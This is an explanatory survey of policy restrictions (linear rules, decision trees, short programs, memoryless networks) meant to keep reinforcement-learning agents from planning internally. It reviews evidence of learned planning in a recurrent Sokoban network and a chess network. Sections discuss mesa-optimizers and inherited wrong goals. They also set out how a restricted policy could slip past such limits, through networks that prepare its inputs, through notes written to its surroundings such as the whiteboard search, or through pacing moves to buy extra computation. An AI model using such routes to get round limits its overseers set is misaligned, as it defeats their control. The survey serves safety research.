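A linear policy multiplies each observed number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives one for Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The policy computes a weighted sum for each of three actions and takes the action with the largest sum. The sum for pushing left is 0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575,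 which is large when the car is already rolling left. The policy compares these sums without computing where any of the three actions would take the car.

A decision tree applies a chain of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one observed number with a fixed threshold, until it reaches a leaf that holds an action. Its only working memory is its current position in the chain, so it cannot add two numbers, let alone predict a state. Growing the tree makes it more like a lookup table rather than a planner.

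The size a tree needs depends heavily on its inputs. In the environment of Dong and colleagues, a tree can need about two million leaves if it receives the state as one number, but only one split if it receives the binary digits separately. A tree that received the distance to the exit from each neighbouring square would choose perfect routes, but only because computing those distances had already required the planning. The exclusion of planning therefore has to cover whatever prepares the inputs as well as the tree.

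Whether a program can carry out a search depends on the language it is written in. A program without loops that reads a fixed number of past observations performs a bounded number of operations. If the language adds loops of any length and a memory that can grow, it can express any search algorithm. Writable memory that lasts from one decision to the next is enough for this, even without loops. The control unit of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a small lookup table, and it can run any algorithm because it can write on a tape and read it later.

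### Training a linear rule directly

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained linear policies for six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator for testing movement control. Each policy computes the motor torques as *Ws* + *b*, where *s* lists the joint positions and velocities, and *W* and *b* are learned weights. After each batch of runs, training estimated how small changes to the weights would affect the reward and adjusted them to increase it. The paper compares the results with published scores for multi-layer networks. The linear policy scored much higher on the swimmer (366 against 131), about the same on the hopper and the humanoid, and 6 to 14% lower on the other three robots.

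Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the training further. Their method starts with a weight matrix *M* full of zeros and draws random matrices δ₁, δ₂ and so on of the same shape. For each one it runs the robot twice, with *M* + νδ and with *M* − νδ, where ν is a small number, and records the rewards *r*₊ and *r*₋. It keeps the *b* directions that produced the highest rewards and updates

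M ← M + (α / (b σ)) × Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ,

where α sets the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The matrix thus moves towards whichever of each pair did better. The method also rescales every input by its running average and spread, and without this step no linear policy learned to control the humanoid. With it, some policies averaged more than 11,500 points, the highest score in the literature at the time.

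Reward on these tasks is an imperfect measure of skill. Mania and colleagues point out that a humanoid that stands still for a full run collects almost 5,000 points, so the near-tie that Rajeswaran and colleagues found at about 6,450 is weak evidence about walking ability. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that the benchmarks have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning a reasonable way to walk.

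The policies were also brittle. Rajeswaran and colleagues' walking robot always started upright in training, and after a small push it fell and could not get up. When some runs started with the robot lying on the ground, the linear policy learned to stand up and move forward, but with a poorer gait than the network's. A linear policy using 500 fixed, random sine functions of the observations did better than the network. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) objects that plain linear policies are unrealistic for tasks with highly complex dynamics.

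### Copying a network into a tree

Trees are harder to train by reward. On cart-pole, where the policy must balance a pole on a moving cart, an existing method for training trees by reward scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, instead trained a neural network first and extracted a tree from it. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

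1. The network, which serves as the teacher, plays the game. VIPER records each state with the teacher's action and fits a tree to these pairs.
2. The tree plays. Its mistakes lead to states that the teacher would have avoided, and VIPER records what the teacher would do in them.
3. VIPER adds the new pairs to the old ones, resamples them so that costly states appear more often, and fits a new tree.
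4. After many rounds (80 for the video game Pong), it keeps the tree that performed best.

VIPER weights each state by how much reward the teacher could lose there through one bad action. The weight is *V*(*s*) minus the lowest *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *V*(*s*) is the reward the teacher would collect from state *s* onward by following its own policy, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward it would collect by taking action *a* first and then following its policy. In Pong, the weight is close to zero while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

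The weighting follows from an exact result. If a student policy π plays for *T* steps, its expected shortfall against the teacher equals the sum over those steps of the expected value of *V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)), in the states that the student itself reaches. Disagreements with the teacher that don't lower the expected return therefore add nothing to the shortfall, and a small tree can ignore them. Bastani and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the shortfall for a more general version of the algorithm, but the proof assumes convexity, which tree fitting lacks.

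VIPER's tree for Pong had 769 nodes and won every point, as its teacher did. The same procedure without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. For cart-pole, three nodes (one question and two leaves) were enough. The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, took 9,757. People can trace any single decision through such a tree, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that they cannot carry out a very deep tree's computations themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible performance for their size, so their scores understate how well trees can perform.

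Trees are also much easier to verify. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs to the Pong tree could shift without changing its action, and this took under three seconds per state. The same calculation for a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

### Searching for a short program

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. Beforehand, they wrote a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. The sketch allowed if-then-else statements that choose between standard engineering controllers. Each controller adds up three terms: the current error, the sum of the last five errors and the latest change.

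The search also begins with a neural teacher. The search first tries short program templates, tunes their constants to match the teacher's actions and picks the program that earns the most reward. That program drives a lap, the teacher labels the situations the program met, and the search looks for a closer match among similar programs. This repeats until the reward stops improving. Without the labels from the program's own laps, the search ran for 12 hours without finding a program that could complete a lap. Without any teacher, it succeeded only on the easier of two tracks, in more than twice the time.

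One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. Its target engine speed is 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The term for the latest change gives the program a kind of anticipation, because it responds to where the engine speed is heading. But the program computes this trend only from past readings and never predicts what a different action would do.

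### Where the gap is small and where it is large

The table compares some of these policies with neural networks. Mania and colleagues read their network scores off published graphs, so those scores are approximate.

| Task and measure | Restricted policy | Its result | Neural network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, reward | Tree, 3 nodes | 200 | 200 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Pong from object positions, points | Tree, 769 nodes | 21 | 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
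| Half-cheetah, reward | Tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah, reward after 10 million steps | Linear, 102 weights | 5,024 | about 11,500 | Mania and colleagues |
| Walker, reward after 1 million steps | Linear | 894 | about 3,500 | Mania and colleagues |
| Walker, reward after 5 million steps | Linear | 4,205 | about 3,500 | Mania and colleagues |
| Racing, easier track, lap time | Program | 61.6 s | 54.3 s | Verma and colleagues |
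| Racing, harder track, lap time | Program | 158.9 s | 109.7 s | Verma and colleagues |

On the half-cheetah, the measured performance loss depends heavily on which network is the comparison. The tree scored only 4% below its teacher, but a network trained with a stronger algorithm scored more than twice as much as the linear policy. A comparison with the teacher measures only what copying loses, so a mediocre teacher makes the gap look small. The networks in the two walker rows were trained with different algorithms, so the rows do not show that the networks stopped improving. Over 100 random starting points, the linear method succeeded about 70% of the time on most of the robots but only 20% on the walker.

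In 2025, Kohler and colleagues made a much broader comparison by copying trained networks into roughly 40,000 linear policies, trees and very small networks. On classic control tasks such as cart-pole and Mountain Car, the copies almost always performed as well as the original networks. On the MuJoCo robots and four Atari video games they did worse on average, though some policies solved Pong and the half-cheetah. Small networks tended to do best on classic control and trees on the Atari games. None of the policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 input numbers. This isn't evidence against trees in particular, because the small networks failed too and the trees had at most 128 nodes, far fewer than VIPER's tree for Pong.

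The Atari results also don't test whether the policies can work from images, because Kohler and colleagues gave them a list of the objects on the screen, as Bastani and colleagues did for Pong. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, recent methods usually assume that a deep network extracts the objects. The restriction doesn't cover that network. If a developer trained it together with the tree, it could in principle do the planning itself and pass the result to the tree as another "object".

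### A tree that copies a planner

Most of these trees and programs are learned from a neural teacher, which may itself plan. Bastani and colleagues deliberately used a planner as the teacher. Their first cart-pole tree earned full reward but did not reliably bring the pole back to upright, and neither did the network it came from. They therefore switched to a classical planner that uses a model of the physics to optimise the actions over the next 50 steps. The tree they extracted from it has three nodes, with a linear formula at each of its two leaves. Each decision takes one comparison and one weighted sum, so the tree itself does not plan. Using an approximation of the physics, they proved that it returns the pole to upright from a small range of starting positions, a property it acquired from the planner.

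A restricted student can still inherit a bad goal from its teacher. Suppose the teacher is the maze agent described by Hubinger and colleagues, which heads for red objects instead of doors. A decision tree that copies it will also head for red objects in situations the data cover, even though the tree represents no objective. If a new wall blocks the way, the teacher works out another route, but the tree outputs whatever action its thresholds assign to the new observation. The tree is therefore less able to pursue any goal, right or wrong, in unfamiliar surroundings. VIPER reduces this weakness by consulting the teacher in states the student reaches during training, but it cannot help in states that neither of them reached.

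A student can fail where its teacher does not. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. A verification program then found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not make this mistake, though it may make others that nobody has found. Because the tree was small enough to examine, the researchers found the faulty region, added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses.

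Inspecting a tree could also expose an inherited goal, for example as a test for the colour red, if the tree is small and its inputs have clear meanings. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) extracts trees from networks, then prunes them in stages so that people can see which branches affect the decisions and the score.

Some methods train a policy without a teacher. *DiPRL* (2026) includes two in its comparisons. One trains a tree directly. The other, π-PRL, trains a softened program whose conditions can be partly true, then keeps only the dominant branches and makes the conditions strict. These changes damage the policy, so it needs another round of training. *DiPRL*'s own method does not need this extra round. A policy trained without a teacher cannot inherit a teacher's goal, but it can still learn harmful rules from the reward.

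### Do simple programs generalise better?

Supporters of programmatic policies reply that a restricted family may perform better in situations that training did not include. In tests by Verma and colleagues on four tracks absent from training, the programs finished every race, and the neural network crashed every time. When two important sensors each failed at random half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, and the network drove 21.

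In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs coped with new tracks because they drove more slowly, so they halved the network's reward for speed and retrained it. Only 13 of 30 training runs on the easier track and four of 15 on the harder one produced a network that could complete a lap. But of the 13 networks from the easier track, about three quarters finished one new track and 69% finished the other. All four networks from the harder track finished both of their new tracks, averaging 2:46 per lap on one of them, against 3:19 for the program.

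The results were similar in Karel, a set of grid puzzles in which the program's robot senses only the squares around it. Earlier researchers had trained networks that took the whole grid as input, and these failed completely on grids of 100 × 100 squares. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network only the nearby squares and its own last action. The network needed its last action to distinguish situations that look identical from nearby, such as going up and going down a staircase. It achieved a perfect score on four of the five puzzles at the larger size, including a maze. The program matched it on two of those four and scored 0.21 and 0.45 on the others. On the fifth puzzle, both nearly always failed. Much of the programs' apparent advantage thus came from their narrow inputs, which a developer can also give to a network.

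Results were mixed on a parking task in which the car had to leave a space tighter than any in training. Two of 30 programs succeeded from all 100 starting positions and none of the 15 networks did, but the networks' average success rate was slightly higher (18% against 16%).

Rajabpour and colleagues then built a maze that they expected to favour programs. It has few walls, so the robot cannot simply follow one, and finding the shortest path requires a record of the squares already visited. Networks with a recurrent memory averaged only 0.09 out of 1. For the programs, they used FunSearch, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite code, here ordinary Python with loops and lists, and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores squares in order of their distance from the start, which scored 1.00 on both the 20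 × 20 mazes used in training and 100 × 100 mazes.

This result comes from a single run. The algorithm assumes that the robot can jump between distant squares, so it searched the maze itself rather than a prediction of it. If it searched a map instead, the same algorithm would be an internal planner, and an automatic process found it without being told to search. Removing loops and lists from the language would exclude such planners again, but it would also exclude the only policy in this comparison that solved the maze.

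## Policies without memory, and the planning found in recurrent ones

A program without loops or lists has nowhere to store a search that takes longer than one decision. Designers can impose a similar limit on a neural network by letting no internal state pass from one time step to the next. The resulting memoryless policy computes each action from the current observation in one forward pass and discards all intermediate results. A recurrent network carries its internal state from step to step, so it can start a calculation at one step and continue it at the next.

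If the agent sees the whole situation, removing memory need not reduce performance in principle. A standard result on Markov decision processes is that some policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any policy with memory. But that policy's choices can be hard to compute. A memoryless nine-layer network has to compute each decision from scratch in nine layers, whereas one that carries its state forward can apply 90 layers of computation to a single plan by its tenth step.

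### Sokoban with and without memory

Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban. In the version researchers usually use, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 room with random walls. It moves up, down, left or right, and moving into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if that corner is not a target, the puzzle can no longer be solved. The agent earns 10 points for finishing and one for each box it puts on a target. It loses one point for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for every step. These rewards encourage the agent to push the nearest box onto the nearest target, even when that blocks the way for another box.

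In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network called DRC to play this game. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer, and each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. DRC(*D*, *N*) has *D* such layers and runs through all of them *N* times, called ticks, before each move. DRC(3,3) therefore performs nine layers of computation per move, and it carries the result over to the next move. The network learned from reward alone, without a model of the game or a search procedure.

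After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen ordinary levels. Of two feedforward networks, which have no memory, a ResNet (a deep network with shortcuts between layers) solved 96% and a plainer convolutional network solved 92%. Memory alone doesn't explain the difference, because a recurrent network whose memory wasn't laid out like the board solved only 74%.

For a closer comparison in the same paper's appendix, Guez and colleagues trained the smallest version, DRC(1,1), with its memory reset at every step. It still solved around 95% of the ordinary levels. This network has only a handful of layers and so has little room for look-ahead, which suggests that rules of thumb are enough for most ordinary levels. They then used this memoryless policy to select harder puzzles, counting a level as "medium" if the policy failed to solve it in ten attempts. The medium set is therefore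 biased against memoryless networks to the extent that they fail on the same puzzles, and the performance gap measured on it probably overstates how much memory helps on puzzles chosen another way.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with longer training. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by one selected training run of each network.

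| Training steps | Ordinary levels, ResNet | Ordinary levels, DRC(3,3) | Medium levels, ResNet | Medium levels, DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8 | 95.4 | 18.6 | 47.9 |
| 500 million | 93.1 | 97.9 | 39.7 | 66.6 |
| 1 billion | 95.4 | 99.2 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| 2 billion | 97.9 | 99.3 | 59.4 | 76.6 |

On the medium levels, the gap shrinks from 29 percentage points to 17 as training continues. The ResNet after two billion steps does as well on ordinary levels as the DRC after 500 million, and their gap on medium levels is only about seven points. Much of the performance lost by removing memory thus seems to come from slower learning, which more training can partly make up for. The ResNet had 3.1 million parameters and the DRC had 1.3 million, so the gap is not due to the ResNet having too few parameters.

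Guez and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Boxworld, where the agent must open coloured boxes in the right order to reach a target. After 200 million steps, the DRC solved about 80% of the levels and the best ResNet about 50%, though several kinds of network eventually came close to a perfect score.

Two of their other findings show the value of a larger network with more computation per move. When training used only 10,000 different levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, while the smaller DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. With seven boxes instead of four, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5. These results are not evidence for memory, because both networks had it and neither test included a feedforward network.

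The gain from extra thinking time depends on memory. Guez and colleagues held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, and its success rate on medium levels rose by about 5%. A memoryless network would gain nothing from this, because it would compute the same result from the same picture at every step.

### A plan drawn on the board

To find out whether a plan caused this behaviour, Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and guessed that it would store its plan as a kind of map. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each answer is one of the four directions or "never". The correct answer depends on what the agent does in the rest of the game, so a successful probe is predicting the agent's future behaviour.

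Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for a given square, and its 160 parameters were too few to solve much of the puzzle. It still did far better than probes that received the raw observation. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input helped the raw-observation probes a good deal but made little difference to those applied to the network's memory. The network therefore seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

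Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They used probes with 10,240 parameters to predict the action up to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than the same probes on the raw observation, so the plan is better pictured as a set of arrows on the board than as a list.

Decoding the arrows after every tick shows how the plan forms. Chains of arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. If each chain grows by one square per tick, a single chain covers a 12-square route in 12 ticks, while two chains growing towards each other take six. In some levels, the arrows first follow a direct route that turns out to be blocked, then switch to a longer one. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave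 it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan became steadily better at predicting what the agent later did.

For the interventions, they built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's memory of squares on the short route, and added an arrow at the square where the long route began. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99% of the first set of levels, depending on the layer, and pushed the box along the long route in 56 to 81% of the second set. With untrained probes, the figures were about 30% for the agent and 4 to 32% for the box.

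The plans and the benefit of extra thinking time also appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues tested copies of the network saved every million steps, up to 50 million. Extra thinking time reliably helped only the copies whose final layer already contained readable plans.

### Fifty steps ahead, and walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar probes in 2024 on much harder levels. Their probe for box movements was right more than 90% of the time, even 50 steps before the move. The median solution to ordinary training levels is 30 steps long, so the plan can extend to the end of many puzzles.

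Their interventions were less successful than those on purpose-built levels. Changing the arrow for a box altered the move as intended in 49% of cases. The network tended not to follow changes that would have driven a box into an obvious dead end. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. The corresponding figures for the agent's own movements were only 7% and 21%. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

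The DRC agent also often walked in a circle, returning to the same square without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They concluded that the cycles give the network time to finish its plan before it makes a move it can't undo.

Several results support this explanation. The plan was worse at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments in other games, scoring 51% rather than 68% on F1, a measure that counts both wrong and missing arrows. It improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. Forcing the agent to idle for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of idle steps, the agent made the same next 30 moves in at least 60%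 of the levels. They also trained new networks that could choose to wait, at a lower penalty than moving. These networks waited more as the penalty for waiting fell, but the total number of steps they spent waiting and circling stayed about the same.

The extra time mainly prevents greedy mistakes. In the levels that the DRC could solve only with six idle steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have those steps.

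A limit on computation per move is therefore weak if the network keeps its memory. DRC(3,3) has nine layers per move, but it learned in training to use more computation by making extra moves. A memoryless policy with no randomness cannot do this. If it returned to the same square with the boxes unmoved, it would receive the same input, choose the same move and circle forever.

### How the network builds its plan

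Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. DRC(3,3)'s memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and identified 59 as path channels. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. People can read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

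The network builds the plan in four ways:

1. Filters that read the picture place the first arrows next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other weights extend each arrow by a square in its own direction. Weaker weights let a path turn a corner, so the network tries to continue straight ahead first.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a path also carry these values back along it and erase its last steps, so that another path can grow.
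4. Arrows in different directions on the same square suppress each other, and the strongest one wins.

The researchers tested parts of this account by changing the network. In a level with two equally good routes, they deleted the weights through which "box down" and "box right" suppress each other, and both routes then stayed active. In another level, the network had to abandon a path that ran into a wall. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the bad path and tried to connect the box to the target through the wall. Earlier evidence that the network evaluates its plans was mostly examples of plans changing, whereas this experiment shows what causes such a change, at least in one level. The researchers also found the extension weights and the competition between arrows in four other networks they trained separately.

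Some path channels store moves for later. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel keeps the second box's move until the first box has passed. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much the network relies on stored plans by erasing the path channels' memory at each step, so that the network had to recompute them from the current picture. This cut the success rate on medium levels by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and erasing that of a random 37 path channels cut it by 41.3%.

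This is close to removing memory from a trained network, and it reduces performance far more than training without memory does. In the 2024 replication, the ResNet solved about 22% fewer medium levels than the DRC. A network trained without memory can learn to make better use of a single pass, whereas removing memory after training leaves a method that depends on it. A developer therefore cannot switch off an existing system's memory to estimate how much worse a system trained without memory would perform.

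Taufeeque and colleagues also criticise the probes used in earlier work, including their own. They argue that a probe finds whatever predicts the agent's behaviour, including channels that merely correlate with the plan, so intervening along the probe's direction changes irrelevant channels as well as the ones that matter. Changing the agent-movement channels directly worked in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the probe. For box movements the improvement was small, from 82.5% to 86.3%. The box probes had therefore found roughly the right information, but a low success rate for an intervention may reflect a poor probe rather than a network that does not use its plan.

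### Does this count as a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim their network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as having both an internal search and an internally represented objective that guides the search.

The evidence for search is fairly good. In the level with two equal routes, both are visible in the path channels after the first tick, before competition between the arrows removes one. The same research group had been more doubtful in 2024, when Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that the DRC does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They had found no sign that it stored a separate value for each plan, and the number of thinking steps a level required bore little relation to how many positions A\*, a standard search program, had to examine to solve it. The later work shows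 that alternatives do exist side by side, but they compete mostly as pieces of path, one square at a time, rather than as complete plans with a score for each.

The evidence for a represented objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the values in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to. Targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones, and the network chooses the path with the stronger values. But these values do not fall as a path gets longer, even though training penalized every step. The network's apparent preference for short routes is instead a side effect of how its plans grow, because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The rest of its apparent objective is roughly to connect boxes to targets through free squares. That could count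 as an objective or as a set of rules for drawing connections, and the definition gives no way to tell the two apart.

The DRC is therefore a mesa-optimizer on a broad reading of the definition, but on a strict reading we would need clearer evidence that it represents a goal. It meets the working definition of internal planning because it forms plans, discards those that fail and acts on the rest. It is not an example of the danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe, since Taufeeque and colleagues call the differences between its values and the training reward benign.

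### Plans in networks without memory

Removing a policy's memory may not stop it from planning. Two of these research groups also looked inside feedforward agents, and both found signs of plans.

Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks, each containing two layers of filters, and ran their probes on every block. The probes' predictions of box movements improved up to about the tenth block, and their predictions of the agent's movements up to about the sixteenth. The network may therefore compute where the boxes should go before it computes how the agent has to walk. In only two of the four levels that the researchers display do the decoded arrows form a complete solution by the tenth block. Interventions at the first block succeeded very often, although the researchers had to make them four times as strong as in the DRC. They describe these results as preliminary evidence.

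Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet with nine blocks. A probe that read all the blocks at once had an F1 score of 84.5%, about the same as the corresponding probe on the DRC, and predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. Probes on single blocks scored at most 63.9%, so different blocks probably compute different parts of the plan. The plan did not improve as the game went on, because the network recomputed it at every step. The researchers report no interventions on this network, so it may not use the information that the probes found. The detailed weight analysis published in 2025 covers only recurrent networks.

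These findings fit the theory of serial depth. One block of a feedforward network can do the same work as one tick of a recurrent network, so a ResNet with 24 blocks can do the work of many ticks. Removing memory limits a plan to what the network can compute in one pass, but it excludes planning only if the network is also very shallow. Researchers have also found evidence of look-ahead outside Sokoban, in a feedforward chess network.

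### The cost when the agent cannot see everything

In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board, so a memoryless policy lacks only computing time. In many other tasks, the current observation leaves out information the agent needs. A memoryless policy can then perform badly even on problems that require no planning.

Suppose a robot carries parcels between two rooms that look identical to its camera. In the left room, moving right earns one point and takes the robot to the right room. In the right room, moving left earns one point and takes it back. If the robot moves the wrong way, it hits a wall, loses one point and stays where it is. A robot that remembers its last successful move alternates directions and earns one point per step.

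A memoryless robot receives the same picture in both rooms, so it has to use the same rule in both. If it always moves right, it earns at most one point and then loses one at every step. It can do better by choosing at random. Let *p* be the probability that it moves right. In the long run, it spends a share 1 − *p* of its time in the left room, where it earns 2*p* − 1 per step on average, and a share *p* in the right room, where it earns 1 − 2*p*. Its average reward is

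(1 − p)(2p − 1) + p(1 − 2p) = −(1 − 2p)².

This is zero when *p* is one half and negative otherwise. The best memoryless policy therefore tosses a coin and earns nothing, although a policy with one bit of memory would earn the maximum.

Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan published a two-state example of this kind in 1994. It shows that memory can greatly improve performance and that the best memoryless policy may have to choose actions at random. That year, Michael Littman showed that even finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard.

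The missing bit in the two rooms has nothing to do with looking ahead. A developer could supply it by adding the robot's last successful move to its input, much as Rajabpour and colleagues gave their Karel network its last action. This restores most of what the task requires and gives the network very little space to store a plan. A longer record of past observations would help in more tasks, but would also make it easier for the network to reconstruct unfinished calculations.

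### Using the world as a memory

A policy without internal memory can also store information in its surroundings and read it later. Suppose both rooms have a lamp that turns on when the robot enters the right room and off when it enters the left one. The lamp then records which of the two rooms the robot entered last, and the rule "move right if the lamp is off and left if it is on" earns the full reward. The policy is still memoryless, because the same picture always produces the same action.

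With more room to write, such a policy can carry out a search. Consider a maze with five squares. The robot starts at A and has to reach the exit at E. One route goes from A through B to E, and the other from A through C and D to E. A whiteboard shows the map, with a 0 at E, and at each step the robot can either write one number on the board or move. It follows two rules:

- If its own square on the map has no number, it finds the lowest number that has an empty square next to it and writes that number plus one in the empty square. It settles ties alphabetically.
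- If its own square has a number, it moves to a neighbouring square whose number is lower by one.

The robot writes 1 at B, 1 at D and 2 at A, then walks through B to the exit. If someone closes the passage between B and E and corrects the map, the same rules produce 1 at D, 2 at C and 3 at A, and the robot takes the other route. This is breadth-first search, and it works in a maze of any size, given a large enough whiteboard. Each decision only compares a few numbers, which a shallow network can do in one pass, and the whiteboard links these passes into a long computation.

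The network and the whiteboard together plan, even though the network does not plan internally under the working definition. A researcher who examined only the network's activations would find a rule for writing the next number, but the combined system would pursue a wrong goal as flexibly as any other planner. The restriction therefore has to cover everything the policy can both write to and read from.

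The example shows only what a memoryless policy could do. A policy that learns from reward might never discover writing, because writing takes time at first and helps only later. Pacing is a reason to be cautious about assuming this, since training did teach the DRC a time-consuming habit whose only benefit was more computation. However, the DRC already had a memory that let it use the extra computation.

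How much a policy can store also depends on the task. In Sokoban, the agent's position can hold at most six bits, since there are 64 squares, and storing anything in the positions of the boxes may make the puzzle unsolvable. A software agent that can edit files has far more space, but its notes are outside the network, where people can inspect or delete them. Deleting everything between steps would stop a search like the one on the whiteboard, but would also destroy any notes the task requires.

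## Board-game networks that choose a move in one pass

A chess position contains nearly everything that matters for the next move, so a chess network can do without memory or notes. If it chooses each move in a single forward pass, any look-ahead has to happen within its layers. Looking ahead helps greatly in both chess and Go, and developers have trained very strong networks for both games. They are therefore a good test of whether a feedforward policy plans when planning would help it win.

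### The network and the search around it

Many of the strongest programs combine a network with a hand-written tree search. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero started from random play and improved by playing against itself, using a network and a search together (DeepMind, 2017). Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves and winners of those games. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, uses the same method. Its network has a policy head, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game.

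The search repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability or have led to good predicted results so far. When it reaches a position it has not examined, it runs the network on that position and uses the predicted result to update its estimates of the moves that led there. The search visits promising moves more often, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

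Training adjusts the policy head to match each move's share of the search visits. If 300 of 400 visits went to a knight move, the target probability for that move is 75%. The network thus learns to predict in one pass the result of a search over hundreds of positions.

With the search switched off, the engine can play the policy head's top move, which takes a single pass through the network. It can also run the value head on the position after each legal move and choose the best move, which takes one pass per legal move. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) point out in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that this second method emulates a search one move deep, although researchers often describe both methods as playing without search.

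### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a Leela network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network stores separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can study which squares matter at which layer.

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6 (the first move), where a black pawn has to capture it (the reply). White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4 (the follow-up). The first move looks like a blunder unless the player considers the follow-up.

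Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that simple rules would get wrong. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded every one in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves. Of the rest, they kept only puzzles in which the large network gave each of those moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

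Their main test is a causal intervention called activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered copy, for example with one pawn added, in which the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that strongly affected the large network's output but barely affected the small network's, so that shallow heuristics would be unlikely to react to them. They then ran the large network on the original puzzle but replaced the activations of one square, in one layer, with those from the altered copy. If the winning move's probability falls sharply, the replaced activations held information the network needed.

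In layer 10, replacing the activations at the follow-up's landing square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Replacing those at the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Those 61 squares exclude the altered square and the landing squares of White's two moves.

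The researchers also found a route by which this information reaches the decision. Attention heads pass information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often carries it from the follow-up's landing square to that of the first move. Blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking the head's 4,095 other connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

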